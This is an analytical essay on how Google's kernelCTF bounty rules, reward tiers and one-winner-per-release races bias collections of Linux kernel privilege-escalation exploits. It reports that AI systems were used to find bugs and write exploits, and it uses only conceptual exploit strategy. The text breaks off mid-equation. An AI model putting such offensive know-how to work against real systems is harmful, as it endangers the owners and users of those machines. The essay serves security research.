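# How bounty rules and exploit sales shape collections of Linux kernel exploits

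## Kernel exploit bounties and the collections they leave behind

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, controls the hardware, and decides which programs may read which files. According to *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder* (Vela, 2022), Google uses it on its employees' computers, on Chromebooks, on Android phones, cars and televisions, and to run its cloud customers' workloads. Other protections on these machines depend on the kernel, so whoever controls it can ignore file permissions, read other users' data and switch off security software.

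Most programs on Linux run with the rights of an ordinary user, while the administrator account, root, has full control of the system. A privilege escalation exploit is a program that starts with an ordinary user's rights and gains root's by making the kernel do something its developers never intended. It does not get anyone into a machine from outside. An attacker needs a foothold first, as The Hacker News pointed out in *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026). A stolen password or a malicious app can provide one. In a cloud data centre, the attacker may be able to rent one, because providers often run many programs side by side in containers, which are isolated environments that share a single kernel. An exploit against that kernel lets the attacker escape the container. The thesis *kernel security in the wild* describes the kernel as a high-value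 target for anyone who wants to install lasting surveillance tools, largely because billions of mobile devices run it.

A kernel bug is a mistake in the kernel's source code, and it is called a vulnerability if it weakens security. An exploit is a program that uses a particular bug to take control of a particular kernel. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack", and turning one into an attack can take a lot of work. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs, found a kernel bug that does harm only when two operations overlap at a precise moment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, hitting that moment at first took more than 15 minutes, and Lee reduced it to about five seconds. His finished exploit contains fixed memory addresses from one build of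 one Linux distribution, so anyone using it on another kernel package has to rebuild it.

A write-up explains the bug, the exploit or both. Calif's *A Race Within A Race*, for example, concerns a bug in the kernel's handling of raw network packets that dates from 2005 and survived until version 6.16. Quang Le, a member of Calif, wrote exploits for the bug and submitted them to Google, and Calif then wrote the article for teaching purposes. Because one bug can have several exploits, a count of bugs is a poor guide to the number of exploits. An exploit may also have no write-up if its owner prefers to keep it secret.

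Security researchers also sort exploits by how much defenders knew. A 0-day exploit uses a bug that is unpatched and undisclosed, while a 1-day (or n-day) exploit uses one that is already patched or public but still present on the machine under attack. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes a 1-day project from start to finish. The bug, the fix and a program that triggered the bug were all public before Anand began, and his work was to get from that trigger to full control.

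### From kCTF to kernelCTF

A bounty programme pays outsiders for showing a company the flaws in its security. In May 2020 Google extended its programme to a hardened test cluster on Google Kubernetes Engine, its cloud service for running containers (Google, 2020). Participants had to break out of a container and read secret strings called flags, as in capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking competitions. Google called the infrastructure kCTF, and the bounty took the same name. A flaw anywhere in the system counted, whether in Linux, Kubernetes, Google's own code or the hardware.

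By August 2022, Vela reported, every flag that participants had captured had come through a Linux kernel bug. Google had by then raised the top reward three times, from $10,000 to $50,337 in November 2021, $91,337 in February 2022 and $133,337 in August 2022. In *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*, Vela (2021) hoped the first increase would encourage new exploitation techniques and quicker fixes. Three months later, in *Roses are red, Violets are blue*, Vela (2022) acknowledged that Google had to pay what researchers expected to get their attention.

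Those three months brought nine submissions. Three of the bugs were already fixed and public when Vela wrote, and Syzkaller, an automated tool that sends the kernel unusual requests until something breaks, had found all three first. This is an early sign that the contents of such a collection depend on the tools people use to find bugs. But three cases are too few to generalize from, and they may not be typical of the nine, since a bug reported by a public tool is likely to be fixed sooner.

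When Google raised its rewards in August 2022, it also began offering extra money for exploits that could get past experimental defences in a custom kernel it had built. These defences, known as mitigations, make whole families of exploits harder to write rather than repairing individual bugs. Google expected them to hinder 10 of the 13 exploits it had received in the past year. From then on, earlier submissions shaped the defences, which helped determine which new submissions would earn the most.

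In June 2023 Google moved kernel exploits into a separate programme, kernelCTF, and returned kCTF to its original terms for everything else. Google had paid out $1.8 million by then. In the preceding year, 60% of submissions had attacked io_uring, a fairly new kernel component that speeds up reading and writing data, as had every submission that got past the experimental defences. In response, Google limited io_uring in its own products. The 60% reflects where paid researchers found it worthwhile to look under that year's settings and prices, and attackers targeting other machines may have looked elsewhere.

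In the same announcement, Google said it would ask researchers to open-source their submissions, including the code. Until then, it had released details of the bugs in a public spreadsheet and summarised the techniques in a "cookbook". The exploits and write-ups published since the announcement make up the programme's corpus.

Google has been consistent about the programme's purpose. Its June 2023 announcement described a pipeline to analyse exploits and to build and measure defences. In its kernelCTF rules, Google says it aims to make kernel bugs harder to exploit by inviting researchers to demonstrate their techniques, and it asks for publication so that researchers can learn from each other. The later *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) sounds more ambitious, crediting the format with improving Google's understanding of the "most widely exploited parts of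 the linux kernel". Because the evidence for that phrase is the submissions, it can only refer to parts that participants exploited. None of these statements presents the programme as a sample of what attackers do, so it would be unfair to criticise Google because it is not one.

*System Register Hijacking*, a research paper on exploitation methods, describes kernelCTF as rewarding new techniques rather than the underlying bugs. That description fits the program's stated purpose better than its pay rules, because a researcher can earn a base reward by using a familiar technique with a bug that nobody has used on that target before. The choice of bug therefore still matters a good deal to what ends up in the corpus.

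### Three targets and a flag

KernelCTF invites attacks on three kinds of kernel, which it calls targets. The LTS target runs the latest long-term kernel, a release line that maintainers patch for years; one build offered in 2026 was 6.12.96. The COS target runs the kernel of Container-Optimized OS, the operating system underneath Google's Kubernetes service. The mitigation target includes Google's experimental defences. Google updates it far less often than the LTS target, so a bug that maintainers have long since fixed elsewhere can remain exploitable there.

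An exploit that works on one target may fail on another. *One shot, Triple kill* (2023), a conference talk, presented the first submission to defeat all three kernelCTF targets with a single bug, which already had a patch. The exploit had to work with different kernel versions, build settings and defences. A kernelCTF entry therefore shows that a bug was exploitable on a named build with a known configuration, not on Linux in general.

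Anand describes the process from the participant's side. Google boots the chosen kernel in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and runs the participant's program there as an ordinary user inside a sandbox. To prove the exploit works, the program must retrieve a flag that only root outside the sandbox can read. A crash earns nothing, and neither does a plausible explanation of how the last step would have worked. This makes the corpus unusually trustworthy in one respect, because its exploits worked at least once on a machine the researcher did not control.

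A captured flag may prove only that an exploit worked once, but an attacker who must avoid crashing the victim's machine would care a great deal about how reliably it works. The public evidence for Anand's entry shows one official capture and no success rate. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) gives a reliability of 97% for another exploit that won a reward in 2026, though that figure comes from the company that built the exploit.

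### How a bug gets into the corpus

A selection effect is a difference between a collection and the larger group it came from, caused by how items entered the collection. Suppose someone tries to learn what a village grows by looking only at the prize table at the autumn show. The table holds enormous marrows and flawless roses, but hardly any of the potatoes that fill most of the gardens. Although every label is accurate, the table is misleading because the gardeners chose what to bring with the prize classes in mind, and a few of the best gardeners took their vegetables to market instead.

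A kernel bug has to pass six filters before it reaches kernelCTF's corpus.

1. Someone finds it. Nebula Security's bug had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011, and the company credits its own AI system, VEGA, with finding it. Until a searcher comes upon such a bug, the corpus cannot contain it, however serious it is.

2. Someone builds an exploit that works on an offered target. A bug in a hardware driver that none of the three targets loads cannot yield a flag, even if millions of machines elsewhere use that driver.

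3. The finder chooses the bounty over a sale. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, usually to governments, without telling the kernel's maintainers. Other hacking contests compete for the same work.

4. The submission wins the slot, the single reward available for one released version of a target. Anand captured a genuine flag on 6.12.96, but an earlier entry already held the slot. His code is public anyway, so a lost slot costs a researcher the base reward without always keeping the exploit out of sight. It may well deter the next person from starting.

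5. The submission is not a duplicate. Google rewards only the first exploit of a given bug on each target, with an exception for new techniques. In PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264*, a researcher recalls shelving a difficult bug, returning to it in autumn 2024, and then discovering that Hyunwoo Kim and Wongi Lee had disclosed it and used it at kernelCTF.

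6. The researcher publishes. Google pays only after the exploit and its documentation have entered its public repository.

Collisions, in which two parties independently find the same bug, seem to be growing more common. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), the kernel's security team writes in its revised reporting guide that bugs found with AI help tend to surface with several researchers at once, often on the same day. The team bases this on experience and gives no count. If this pattern holds, the fifth filter will remove a growing share of finished work.

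Lee's exploit, prepared for a different contest, shows how much chance can affect what passes the filters. The contest was TyphoonPwn 2026, whose Linux category had three prizes. Lee was drawn eighth of eleven entrants, and the category closed before his turn because three earlier entrants had won. Another researcher, Kyle Zeng, had also reported the same bug shortly before the event. Neither setback had anything to do with the exploit's quality. The exploit became public because STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) described the work and the firm released the code. As of late July 2026, The Hacker News had found no entry for the bug in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks, and no official report of its use.

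Filters of this kind can distort a comparison when the inclusion probability, the chance that a bug of a given kind ends up in the corpus, is high for some kinds and close to zero for others. The second filter alone makes such differences likely, since Google decides which kernel components its targets contain. If the filters removed all kinds of bugs at the same rate, the corpus would be small but otherwise representative, and the comparison would suffer little.

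There is reason to expect some overlap between a corpus built from bounty submissions and the bugs that capable attackers use. Servers and phones share kernel code, so a bug that wins a server bounty may also exist in a phone. A team at Seoul National University earned a kernelCTF reward with a bug it calls "Bad Epoll", which could also affect the latest Android devices, as gHale reported in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026). However, none of kernelCTF's targets is a phone, and Google has long paid for Android exploits through a separate programme with higher top rewards. Attackers also do not need to be the first to exploit a new kernel build, and they have strong reasons not to publish their exploits.

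Evaluations of AI systems now draw on the corpus of bounty exploits. Wang and colleagues took some of their benchmark's kernel tasks from kernelCTF, and *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used exploits from Google's repository among its sources. If the bounty favours certain kinds of bug, a model's score on such tasks reflects its skill with those kinds, and the model could be better or worse at exploiting the bugs that attackers prefer.

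## Target settings and payout tiers

The Linux source code contains far more components than any one machine needs, so whoever builds a kernel chooses which to include. Google's choices for its kernelCTF targets therefore rule out many bugs, and its payout tiers make some of the remaining bugs worth several times as much as others.

### What the targets contain

Google wrote one version of its rules shortly before it moved the LTS target from kernel 6.1 to 6.6, probably around the end of 2023. Under those rules, the LTS target had the same settings as Container-Optimized OS, but without io_uring. The 6.6 builds would also leave out nftables, the kernel's system for filtering network packets. Google replaces the LTS build every two to four weeks on average. By early 2026 the target had reached 6.12.67, one of the builds that Corgea, a security company, lists as vulnerable to Bad Epoll.

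The COS target follows the live system's settings and includes both io_uring and nftables. Its kernels are older than the LTS target's. When LTS was on 6.1, researchers could attack COS kernels 5.10 and 5.15, so an nftables bug could still earn money on COS after it could no longer earn any on LTS.

Google kept the mitigation target on 6.1.55 while the LTS target moved to newer kernels. To earn a reward on the mitigation target, an exploit must clearly defeat Google's experimental defences. If the defences protect against use of freed memory but not buffer overflows, an exploit that relies on an overflow earns nothing. An exploit must also work in at least 70% of runs, because one defence relies on chance and an exploit might otherwise get past it by luck.

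Smaller settings also affect which bugs can win a flag. Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel*, a glossary, notes that the scheduler on the paid target cannot interrupt kernel code partway through its work. Some race bugs, which need two operations to overlap, appear only on kernels that allow such interruptions, so they cannot win a flag on this target, although they may be a problem elsewhere. Google's choices affect the techniques available to researchers as well. In 2021, Google warned participants that its hardened lab did not offer the easiest routes to an exploit.

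The targets use the settings of a cloud server's operating system and run in virtual machines, which don't need drivers for desktop graphics cards or for the graphics chips and radio modems in phones.

According to a July post on the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026), a security project, roughly 130 bugs have been exploited at kernelCTF, and only about ten of them, less than 8%, are candidates for gaining root on Android. The post presents Bad Epoll as one of the ten, and anyone promoting that bug has a reason to stress its rarity. Calling a bug a candidate also doesn't mean that an exploit for it has been tested on Android. The figure measures how much of the corpus might matter to phones. The share of phone attacks that the corpus covers could be even smaller, because it contains no exploits for phone drivers.

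Google pays no more for a bug that also works over a network than for one that does not. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a bug in the kernel code that sets up internet connections. Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a program that uses the bug to gain root on servers that accept multipath TCP, a way of sending one connection over several network paths. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found about 2.1 million servers reachable in this way. Such bugs are rare, so leaving them out would hardly change a count of kernel bugs, but it would matter much more to a defender, because an attacker with a remote bug does not need existing access to the machine.

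### The reward table

Several of Google's rewards are higher for exploits that work without user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as administrator inside a confined environment. The user can then reach kernel code normally reserved for administrators, such as the code for configuring networks.

The LTS and COS amounts below come from the rules as they stood around the end of 2023. The mitigation amount dates from August 2022, when Google introduced $21,000 bonuses, as SC Media's *google ups linux kernel vulnerability bounties* reported.

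| Target | Reward | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | Base | $21,337 | First valid submission for that kernel version |
| LTS | Reliability bonus | $10,000 | At least 90% of runs capture the flag |
| LTS | Reduced attack surface bonus | $20,000 | No user namespaces |
| LTS | 0-day bonus | $20,000 | No patch in the main kernel and no public disclosure |
| COS | Higher tier | $21,000 | Neither user namespaces nor io_uring |
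| COS | Lower tier | $10,500 | User namespaces or io_uring |
| Mitigation | Single award | $21,000 | Clear bypass of the defences, at least 70% reliability |

The four LTS amounts total $71,337. With the higher COS tier and the mitigation award, a researcher can earn $113,337 for one bug. In June 2023 Google stated a maximum of $133,337 per submission. The $20,000 difference is probably the reward for a novel technique. Google grants this reward at its discretion, and researchers can claim it even for a bug that somebody has already exploited.

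In 2021 Google paid a base reward of $31,337, which equals the later LTS base of $21,337 plus the $10,000 reliability bonus. Google also gave the bonus automatically to valid submissions from before 8 September 2023. It seems to have split the old base in two and required researchers to show that their exploits worked consistently to earn the other $10,000. An exploit that needs Google to supply the kernel's randomised memory address cannot get this bonus, however often it succeeds.

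Two payouts from 2026 suggest that the amounts were still in force. gHale reported that the Seoul team received $92,337 for Bad Epoll, which equals the full $71,337 for LTS plus the higher COS tier. The exploit also fits those tiers. It was a 0-day with a 99% success rate, it attacked epoll, a core feature that ordinary programs use all the time, and Corgea names one LTS build and one COS build as its targets. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes the other payout, for an exploit against COS. The reward is $10,500 in the title, which matches the lower COS tier, but $10,050 in the text, presumably a slip. Google could have rearranged the tiers and left these totals unchanged, but that seems unlikely.

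### Working out one payout

CVE-2025-38001 is a bug in net/sched, the part of the kernel that decides when network packets leave a machine. In 2025, its finders earned roughly $82,000 with a 0-day exploit that worked on all three targets. The LTS base, the reliability bonus and the 0-day bonus come to $51,337, and the mitigation award raises that to $72,337. Adding the lower COS tier gives $82,837, which is close to what they earned, while the higher tier would give $93,337, which is clearly too much.

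One would also expect the lower tier, because changing how the kernel schedules packets takes administrator rights, which an ordinary user can get only inside a user namespace. For the same reason, the finders could not have claimed the $20,000 for avoiding namespaces.

A rounded total alone cannot show which awards an exploit received, because other combinations come close. An exploit with both $20,000 LTS bonuses and one $21,000 award, but no reliability bonus, would earn $82,337. It would have to avoid user namespaces and win on only two targets, and this exploit does neither.

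Google would have paid the same team $113,337, or $30,500 more, for an equally good bug that needed no namespace. The difference reflects where the bug sits in the kernel, since either bug would have given the team the same control over the same machines.

### Which bug is worth weeks of work

An exploit for a patched bug that needs user namespaces and often fails earns $31,837 if it wins on both LTS and COS. A reliable 0-day exploit that doesn't need user namespaces earns $92,337 on the same two targets, nearly three times as much. A researcher who has both bugs but time to exploit only one would clearly choose the 0-day, provided nobody else submits an exploit for it first.

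The supply of bugs favors exploits that need namespaces, because namespaces open up a lot of code. A reliable 0-day exploit of this kind earns $61,837 on LTS and COS, but someone who can write two in the time it takes to write one without namespaces would make $123,674 instead of $92,337. This trade-off is realistic, and it may explain why participants keep submitting network bugs despite the lower rate. The price list is therefore of limited use for predicting which bugs will dominate without knowing how hard each kind is to find.

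Raising an exploit's success rate from 60% to 90% on the LTS target adds $10,000 to the payout, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds nothing. Many researchers will therefore stop at 90%. An attacker who gets only one try at a closely watched machine would probably keep improving the exploit, so exploits from the bounty may be less reliable than those used elsewhere.

AI could change these calculations, because "weeks of work" may no longer be the main expense. Hackaday reported that OpenAI ran an automated search of the kernel in mid-October 2026, using an unreleased model, and obtained 948 working privilege escalation exploits for about $1,279 each. Even the lowest COS award is eight times that. But OpenAI attacked an ordinary desktop version of Linux, whose settings differ from those of Google's targets, and the average cost doesn't include adapting an exploit. kernelCTF also pays only one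 winner per release, so nobody could collect awards for all 948 exploits. Cheap automated searching still seems likely to change the discount for bugs that are tedious to find, because machines can do the tedious reading.

### The io_uring episode

Google's treatment of io_uring comes close to a natural experiment, in which somebody changes a real-world condition for their own reasons and an observer compares what happens before and after. The component accounted for 60% of submissions in the year before June 2023. Google paid out around $1 million for io_uring exploits, more than half of everything it had paid since the programme began.

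Google then restricted io_uring, writing that it was still under active development, continued to have severe bugs, and gave attackers strong building blocks for exploits. The company considered it safe only for use by trusted components. Google disabled io_uring on its production servers, according to the text of the announcement on the oss-sec mailing list.

Google applied the same policy to the bounty. Io_uring exploits, previously the most common way to win, could no longer win on the LTS target. On COS they could still win, but for half the money. The announcement didn't change the io_uring code, so any machine elsewhere that still ran it was as exposed as before. A corpus that begins in June 2023 will contain fewer io_uring exploits than the bounty's earlier record, but this is not evidence that io_uring had become safer.

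In July 2023, a member of kernelCTF's staff discussed CVE-2023-21400, an io_uring bug that affected Android, in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2023). The programme had received no submission for the bug, and the staff member had read about it in the news. This is only one case, and the restriction may not be why nobody submitted the bug. The staff member also wrote that Google does not explicitly coordinate the rules of its bounty programmes and that their disclosure policies differ. Any of these factors could deter an Android researcher from submitting to kernelCTF.

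The experiment is also flawed because in June 2023 Google changed the reward structure, moved its focus from its Kubernetes service to the latest stable kernel, and announced that it would ask for publication. Researchers had also been searching io_uring for at least a year, so some would have moved on anyway. The restriction certainly removed io_uring exploits from the LTS target, but it is harder to tell how much it affected what researchers chose to study next.

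### Where researchers went next

Google lists some details of every submission in a public spreadsheet, so anyone can count bugs by component and year. The evidence below is weaker than such a count because it consists of participants' accounts and individual entries.

Many participants seem to have turned to nftables. *Clash, Burn, and Exploit*, InfoconDB's entry for a talk at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, describes three nftables bugs that the speakers found while competing in kernelCTF. It also links to a published exploit for another nftables bug, CVE-2023-4004. The exploit's folder name lists all three targets.

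By the end of 2024, exploit writers had shifted their attention to net/sched. u1f383 (2025) reported in *from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF* that many of the bugs exploited since then were in net/sched and often followed similar patterns. Later entries are more varied. The raw-packet bug that Calif wrote up was in the kernel's packet sockets. Nebusec's 2026 exploit used a bug in netfilter, the larger packet-filtering framework that includes nftables, and Bad Epoll was outside the network code.

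| Period | Component | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2023 | io_uring | 60% of submissions |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | nftables | At least four bugs |
| End of 2024 to February 2025 | net/sched | "Many" bugs, according to u1f383 |
| 2025 | net/sched, packet sockets | At least one bug each |
| Early 2026 | netfilter, epoll | At least one bug each |

The order of events is consistent with researchers following Google's settings. They moved to nftables after Google restricted io_uring, and net/sched became prominent after Google planned to drop nftables from the LTS target. However, the minimum counts from 2023 onwards are far too small to show proportions, and there is another explanation for the clusters.

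Researchers learn from each other's published work. Long, a recent addition to the qriousec security team, chose nftables as a first target because many public articles covered it and a mentor had exploited it in Google's bounty and at the Pwn2Own contest. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes reading bounty entries to see which components were producing the most bugs and what mistakes to look for. Many of the recent bugs were in net/sched, so h0mbre looked there. While practising on a known net/sched bug, u1f383 came across two new ones, but other participants exploited both first.

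A component can dominate the corpus for a while because researchers learned how to search it from the first few write-ups. Google's settings may start such a cluster by blocking the component researchers previously favoured, but publication helps it grow. Twenty bugs in one component are therefore not 20 independent signs that it is dangerous, since several may be in the corpus only because somebody published the first.

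### Android rewards in 2026

Google redirected researchers again in 2026, when it overhauled its rewards for Android and Chrome. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* links the overhaul to a surge in the use of AI tools for finding bugs. For Android, Google now prioritizes bugs with the highest impact on users and kinds that AI tools have more trouble finding. It is also shifting its focus on Linux kernel bugs to components it maintains, except where there is concrete proof.

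Google raised its top prizes at the same time, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The maximum reward for attacking the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that needs no action from the user and persists on the chip. Without persistence, the reward rose from $500,000 to $750,000. Stealing data from the phone's secure element can now earn up to $375,000, up from $250,000.

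A bug in the general Linux kernel that also affects phones has probably lost value under these terms. In 2021 Google told kCTF participants that exploits that worked on Android might also qualify for Android rewards. Since the overhaul, a researcher who wants the second payment will probably need to do more to prove that the bug is exploitable on Android, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. If so, kernelCTF would still receive the server version of such exploits, but fewer people would build the phone version. This is a guess about incentives, and testing it would require comparing the number of Android kernel reports before and after the overhaul.

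Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for the open-source software it releases, because automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid. Google asked researchers to take their findings to its other programmes. KernelCTF is better protected against invalid submissions, since an invalid exploit does not capture a flag, and it may attract some of the people Google has turned away.

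### Do the payouts follow real risk?

One could defend the price list as tracking the danger to Google's own servers. The LTS and COS targets both use the settings of Container-Optimized OS, and Google stopped paying for io_uring exploits on LTS after it disabled io_uring on its production servers, where those exploits would no longer work. On this view, the absence of phone drivers is not a flaw either, since cloud servers don't have them.

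This explains the settings well, but the prices less well. Customers run the COS kernel, yet a COS exploit earns at most $21,000, while an LTS exploit can earn $71,337. COS targets broadly follow LTS targets to newer kernels, which Google could cite in defence of the gap. When the LTS target was about to leave version 6.1, Google was preparing to move one of its COS targets to that version. But COS included nftables and the 6.6 LTS builds did not, so the highest rewards excluded a component that customers' machines contained. The mitigation target is even further from daily use, because it exists to test experimental defences.

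Google said in June 2023 that it wanted to align incentives with its "areas of interest", which it named as the latest stable kernel and its mitigations. That seems the best description of the tiers. Google pays most for what it wants to learn about, which partly overlaps with the risk to its servers.

Even if Google's rewards matched its own risk perfectly, they would be a poor guide to other people's risk. A company that still runs io_uring faces a danger that Google has removed, and phone owners depend on drivers that kernelCTF has never offered as targets. Google also has no payout tier for components that attackers are known to exploit, so two bugs that meet the same conditions earn the same reward, even if criminals have exploited the component containing one bug for years and have never exploited the component containing the other.

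## One winner per kernel release

Even for the best-paid kind of exploit, Google rewards only the first submission for each released version of the LTS target. It replaces that version every two to four weeks on average, so between 13 and 26 LTS submissions can earn a reward each year. If researchers finish 100 working LTS exploits in a year, at least 74 will earn nothing on that target that year, however good they are.

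The COS target also has one slot per version, and new versions come out every few weeks. Google offers two COS kernels at a time, which creates more openings, but it pays only once for a bug that works on both. A researcher who submits a valid 0-day exploit for LTS can also claim the COS reward, even if someone else already holds that COS slot. Google's rules contain no per-version limit for the mitigation target, and a novel technique can win a reward on any target at any time.

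These other routes probably supply much of the corpus. By July 2026, kernelCTF had run for about 160 weeks, and the post on Openwall's mailing-list archive counted roughly 130 exploited bugs. Google's stated pace would produce 40 to 80 LTS versions in that time. So at least 50 of those bugs never won an LTS slot, unless the pace was faster than Google stated or the post also counted exploits that earned nothing.

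The wording of the slot rule dates from around the end of 2023, but Google still seems to apply it. In October 2025, *analyze linux kernel 1 day 0aeb54ac* (u1f383, 2025) examined the bug behind what another researcher had called the latest 1-day slot, a flaw in the kernel's code for encrypted connections. In 2026, Anand lost a slot to an earlier entry. Neither case confirms that new versions still appear every two to four weeks, so the range of 13 to 26 is less certain for 2026 than the rule is.

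### The race of May 2025

In May 2025 each new LTS version opened at 12:00 UTC, and several teams could be waiting with finished exploits. Timothy Herchen, who wrote about that month's race, described what a team had to do once the slot opened:

1. Connect to Google's server and solve a proof of work, a puzzle that costs the connecting computer some calculation. Servers use such puzzles to stop people from flooding them with requests.
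2. Wait for Google to start a virtual machine with the new kernel.
3. Run the exploit and read the flag.
4. Send the flag to Google through an online form.

An earlier winner had finished all of this in 4.5 seconds. In May the winning team took 3.6 seconds, using the net/sched exploit that earned roughly $82,000 across the three targets. Two team members, William Liu and Savino Dicanosa, later presented the exploit at the Hexacon security conference.

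The steps have to be automated because nobody can type that fast. Google's procedure for unpatched bugs makes this easier, because teams submit the flag and a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file containing the exploit, in the first form. A team can pack the file and calculate the checksum days earlier, so the flag is the only essential item it can't prepare before noon.

Google removed the proof-of-work puzzle on 28 May 2025. According to Conference Intel's *An RbTree Family Drama*, an AI-written review of the Hexacon talk, the team had broken the puzzle so badly that Google retired it permanently. The review is weak evidence of Google's reasons, but its explanation is plausible. A team that solved the puzzle a second faster than its rivals could win with a slower exploit, and Google learns nothing about the kernel from how fast a team solves a puzzle. With the puzzle gone, the speed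 of the exploit itself probably matters more, as do the machine's startup time and the quality of the team's connection.

Not every slot is claimed within seconds. When h0mbre was starting work on a bug, the slot for one of the two COS kernels was still unclaimed, although Google had already announced that kernel's replacement. h0mbre later missed a COS slot by hours, while another contest ended in 3.6 seconds. Google's public spreadsheet includes the time each flag arrived. Comparing those times with the opening times would show how many slots were claimed within seconds, and that count would be more useful than the two famous results.

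### What a race of seconds rewards

Exploit writers often delay the kernel deliberately, because a well-timed pause can make an almost impossible race bug reliable to exploit. Calif's exploit for the packet-socket bug holds a window open for one second. Nebusec's netfilter exploit sets a timer that fires after about a second. SSD Secure Disclosure's *LPE via refcount imbalance in the af_unix of Ubuntu’s Kernel* describes an exploit that stalls an operation for a few seconds. Its author disclosed the bug at the TyphoonPwn contest in 2025, according to a Telegram channel on Linux kernel exploits. An attacker would hardly notice these delays, but in May 2025 one extra second would have raised the winning time from 3.6 seconds to 4.6, slower than the earlier winner.

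None of the three exploits had to win a race on the LTS target. Calif's was entered for the mitigation target, where the rules set no limit per version, and Nebusec's won on COS. This is consistent with slower exploits doing better on targets other than LTS, but three cases chosen because they contain a pause cannot establish it.

Lee Jia Jie of STAR Labs wrote an even slower exploit for TyphoonPwn 2026. He ran the final version ten times on a laptop similar to the contest machine, and every run succeeded. The quickest run took 9 seconds, two and a half times as long as the entire kernelCTF race, and the slowest took 111. Six of the ten finished within 11 seconds.

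Lee could have avoided some of that time. His program checked only occasionally whether it had succeeded, and he found that many of the 10-second runs had succeeded much sooner. He also blamed the longest runs on the laptop slowing down as it got hot. Under TyphoonPwn's rules he had little reason to fix either problem, while a kernelCTF entrant would have fixed the first before doing anything else. The speed of a published exploit therefore depends on the contest its author had in mind as well as on the bug.

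In most failed attempts the kernel dropped the request without harm, so even his first version, which took more than 15 minutes, could keep trying. An attacker renting space on a cloud server could leave such a program running overnight. For that attacker, a slow exploit that fails quietly is better than a fast one that sometimes crashes the machine, but in a race for a slot the fast one would be better if it happened to work that day.

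Reliability matters in a race because after a crash the team has to start another virtual machine, and a rival may submit in the meantime. An exploit that works 60% of the time will lose about four in ten close races for this reason alone.

Teams also need to prepare for each new kernel, since its code may be at different addresses from the previous one's. A team has less to repair before noon if its exploit carries over from one build to the next. Lee, whose exploit relied on fixed addresses, wrote that if he started again he might try a data-only approach, which changes the kernel's data without redirecting its code. The winners of the May 2025 race had built a data-only exploit, and according to Thinkst's *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025), it worked on major Linux distributions as well as on all of kernelCTF's standard targets. Nebusec instead relied on code fragments present in two builds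 of the same COS kernel.

Race bugs still get into the corpus. The same Telegram channel lists a kernelCTF entry for another one in net/sched, CVE-2025-38477, and the race bug that a PT SWARM researcher shelved became someone else's entry. The sprint penalises exploits that are still slow when finished, and Lee's improvements show how much an author can sometimes speed one up. But this means extra work on a kind of bug that PT SWARM already describes as demanding significant time and effort, with no assurance of a slot, so some researchers will choose an easier bug.

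Comparing how long the winning exploits take to run would test for this bias. Google already runs each published exploit repeatedly to measure its reliability, so recording the times would add little work. If LTS winners were much faster than mitigation winners, the slot rule would be a likely cause. However, getting past the extra defences also takes time, so the fairest comparison would be between exploits for the same bug on both targets.

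### A queue instead of a sprint

TyphoonPwn 2026 also had more entrants than prizes, but its organisers set the order at random, giving each participant in the Linux category a queue number the day before the contest. Participants could then either submit an exploit and a write-up or withdraw. The first three to gain root would win $70,000, $35,000 and $17,500, and the category would then close. Each participant had three attempts within 30 minutes and could debug the exploit between attempts.

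These terms are much more lenient toward slow or unreliable exploits. A run of 111 seconds fits easily into half an hour. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 94%.

Lee was eighth in line, so the organisers would run his exploit only if at least five of the seven people ahead of him failed. If each of the seven had an even chance of success, he would have had about a 23% chance of getting a turn. If each had an 80% chance, his would have been about 0.5%. He submitted his exploit anyway, but three others won before his turn came.

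Lee fared worse than most losing kernelCTF entrants, because nobody tested his exploit. But a random queue biases a collection of exploits less than a race does. Suppose that 11 equally reliable exploits enter a random queue and three win. Each has a 27% chance of winning, whether it takes four seconds or four minutes, so the winners are a small but fair sample of the entrants. If the same 11 exploits race for one slot, the fastest will win nearly every time, and any kinds of bug that fast exploits tend to use will be overrepresented among the winners.

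In a queue ordered by a random draw, someone who gets a late place and has another buyer in mind can withdraw, so the exploits the contest loses are no longer a random selection. Others may spend months on an exploit and never get a turn. Google uses something between a race and a draw for kvmCTF, a separate bounty for attacks on the software that hosts virtual machines. Participants book time on a test server in advance, so they don't need to make their exploits seconds faster, although whoever books first can still go first.

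### How much re-entry helps

A researcher who loses the slot can often try again in a few weeks, which is the usual defence of the slot rule. For example, while h0mbre was investigating a bug, Google announced new COS kernels that still lacked the fix, so the bug would have remained usable in the next round. If the rule only delayed exploits, it would have little effect on what the corpus eventually contained.

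A simple model shows how far this defence goes. Let *w* be the probability that an exploit wins a slot when its author enters, and let *q* be the probability that the bug is lost before the next slot, because somebody fixes it or a rival uses it first. The exploit wins at once with probability *w*. Otherwise it survives to the next slot with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) and is back where it started. The probability *P* that it eventually wins is therefore

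*P* = *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)*P*,

which gives

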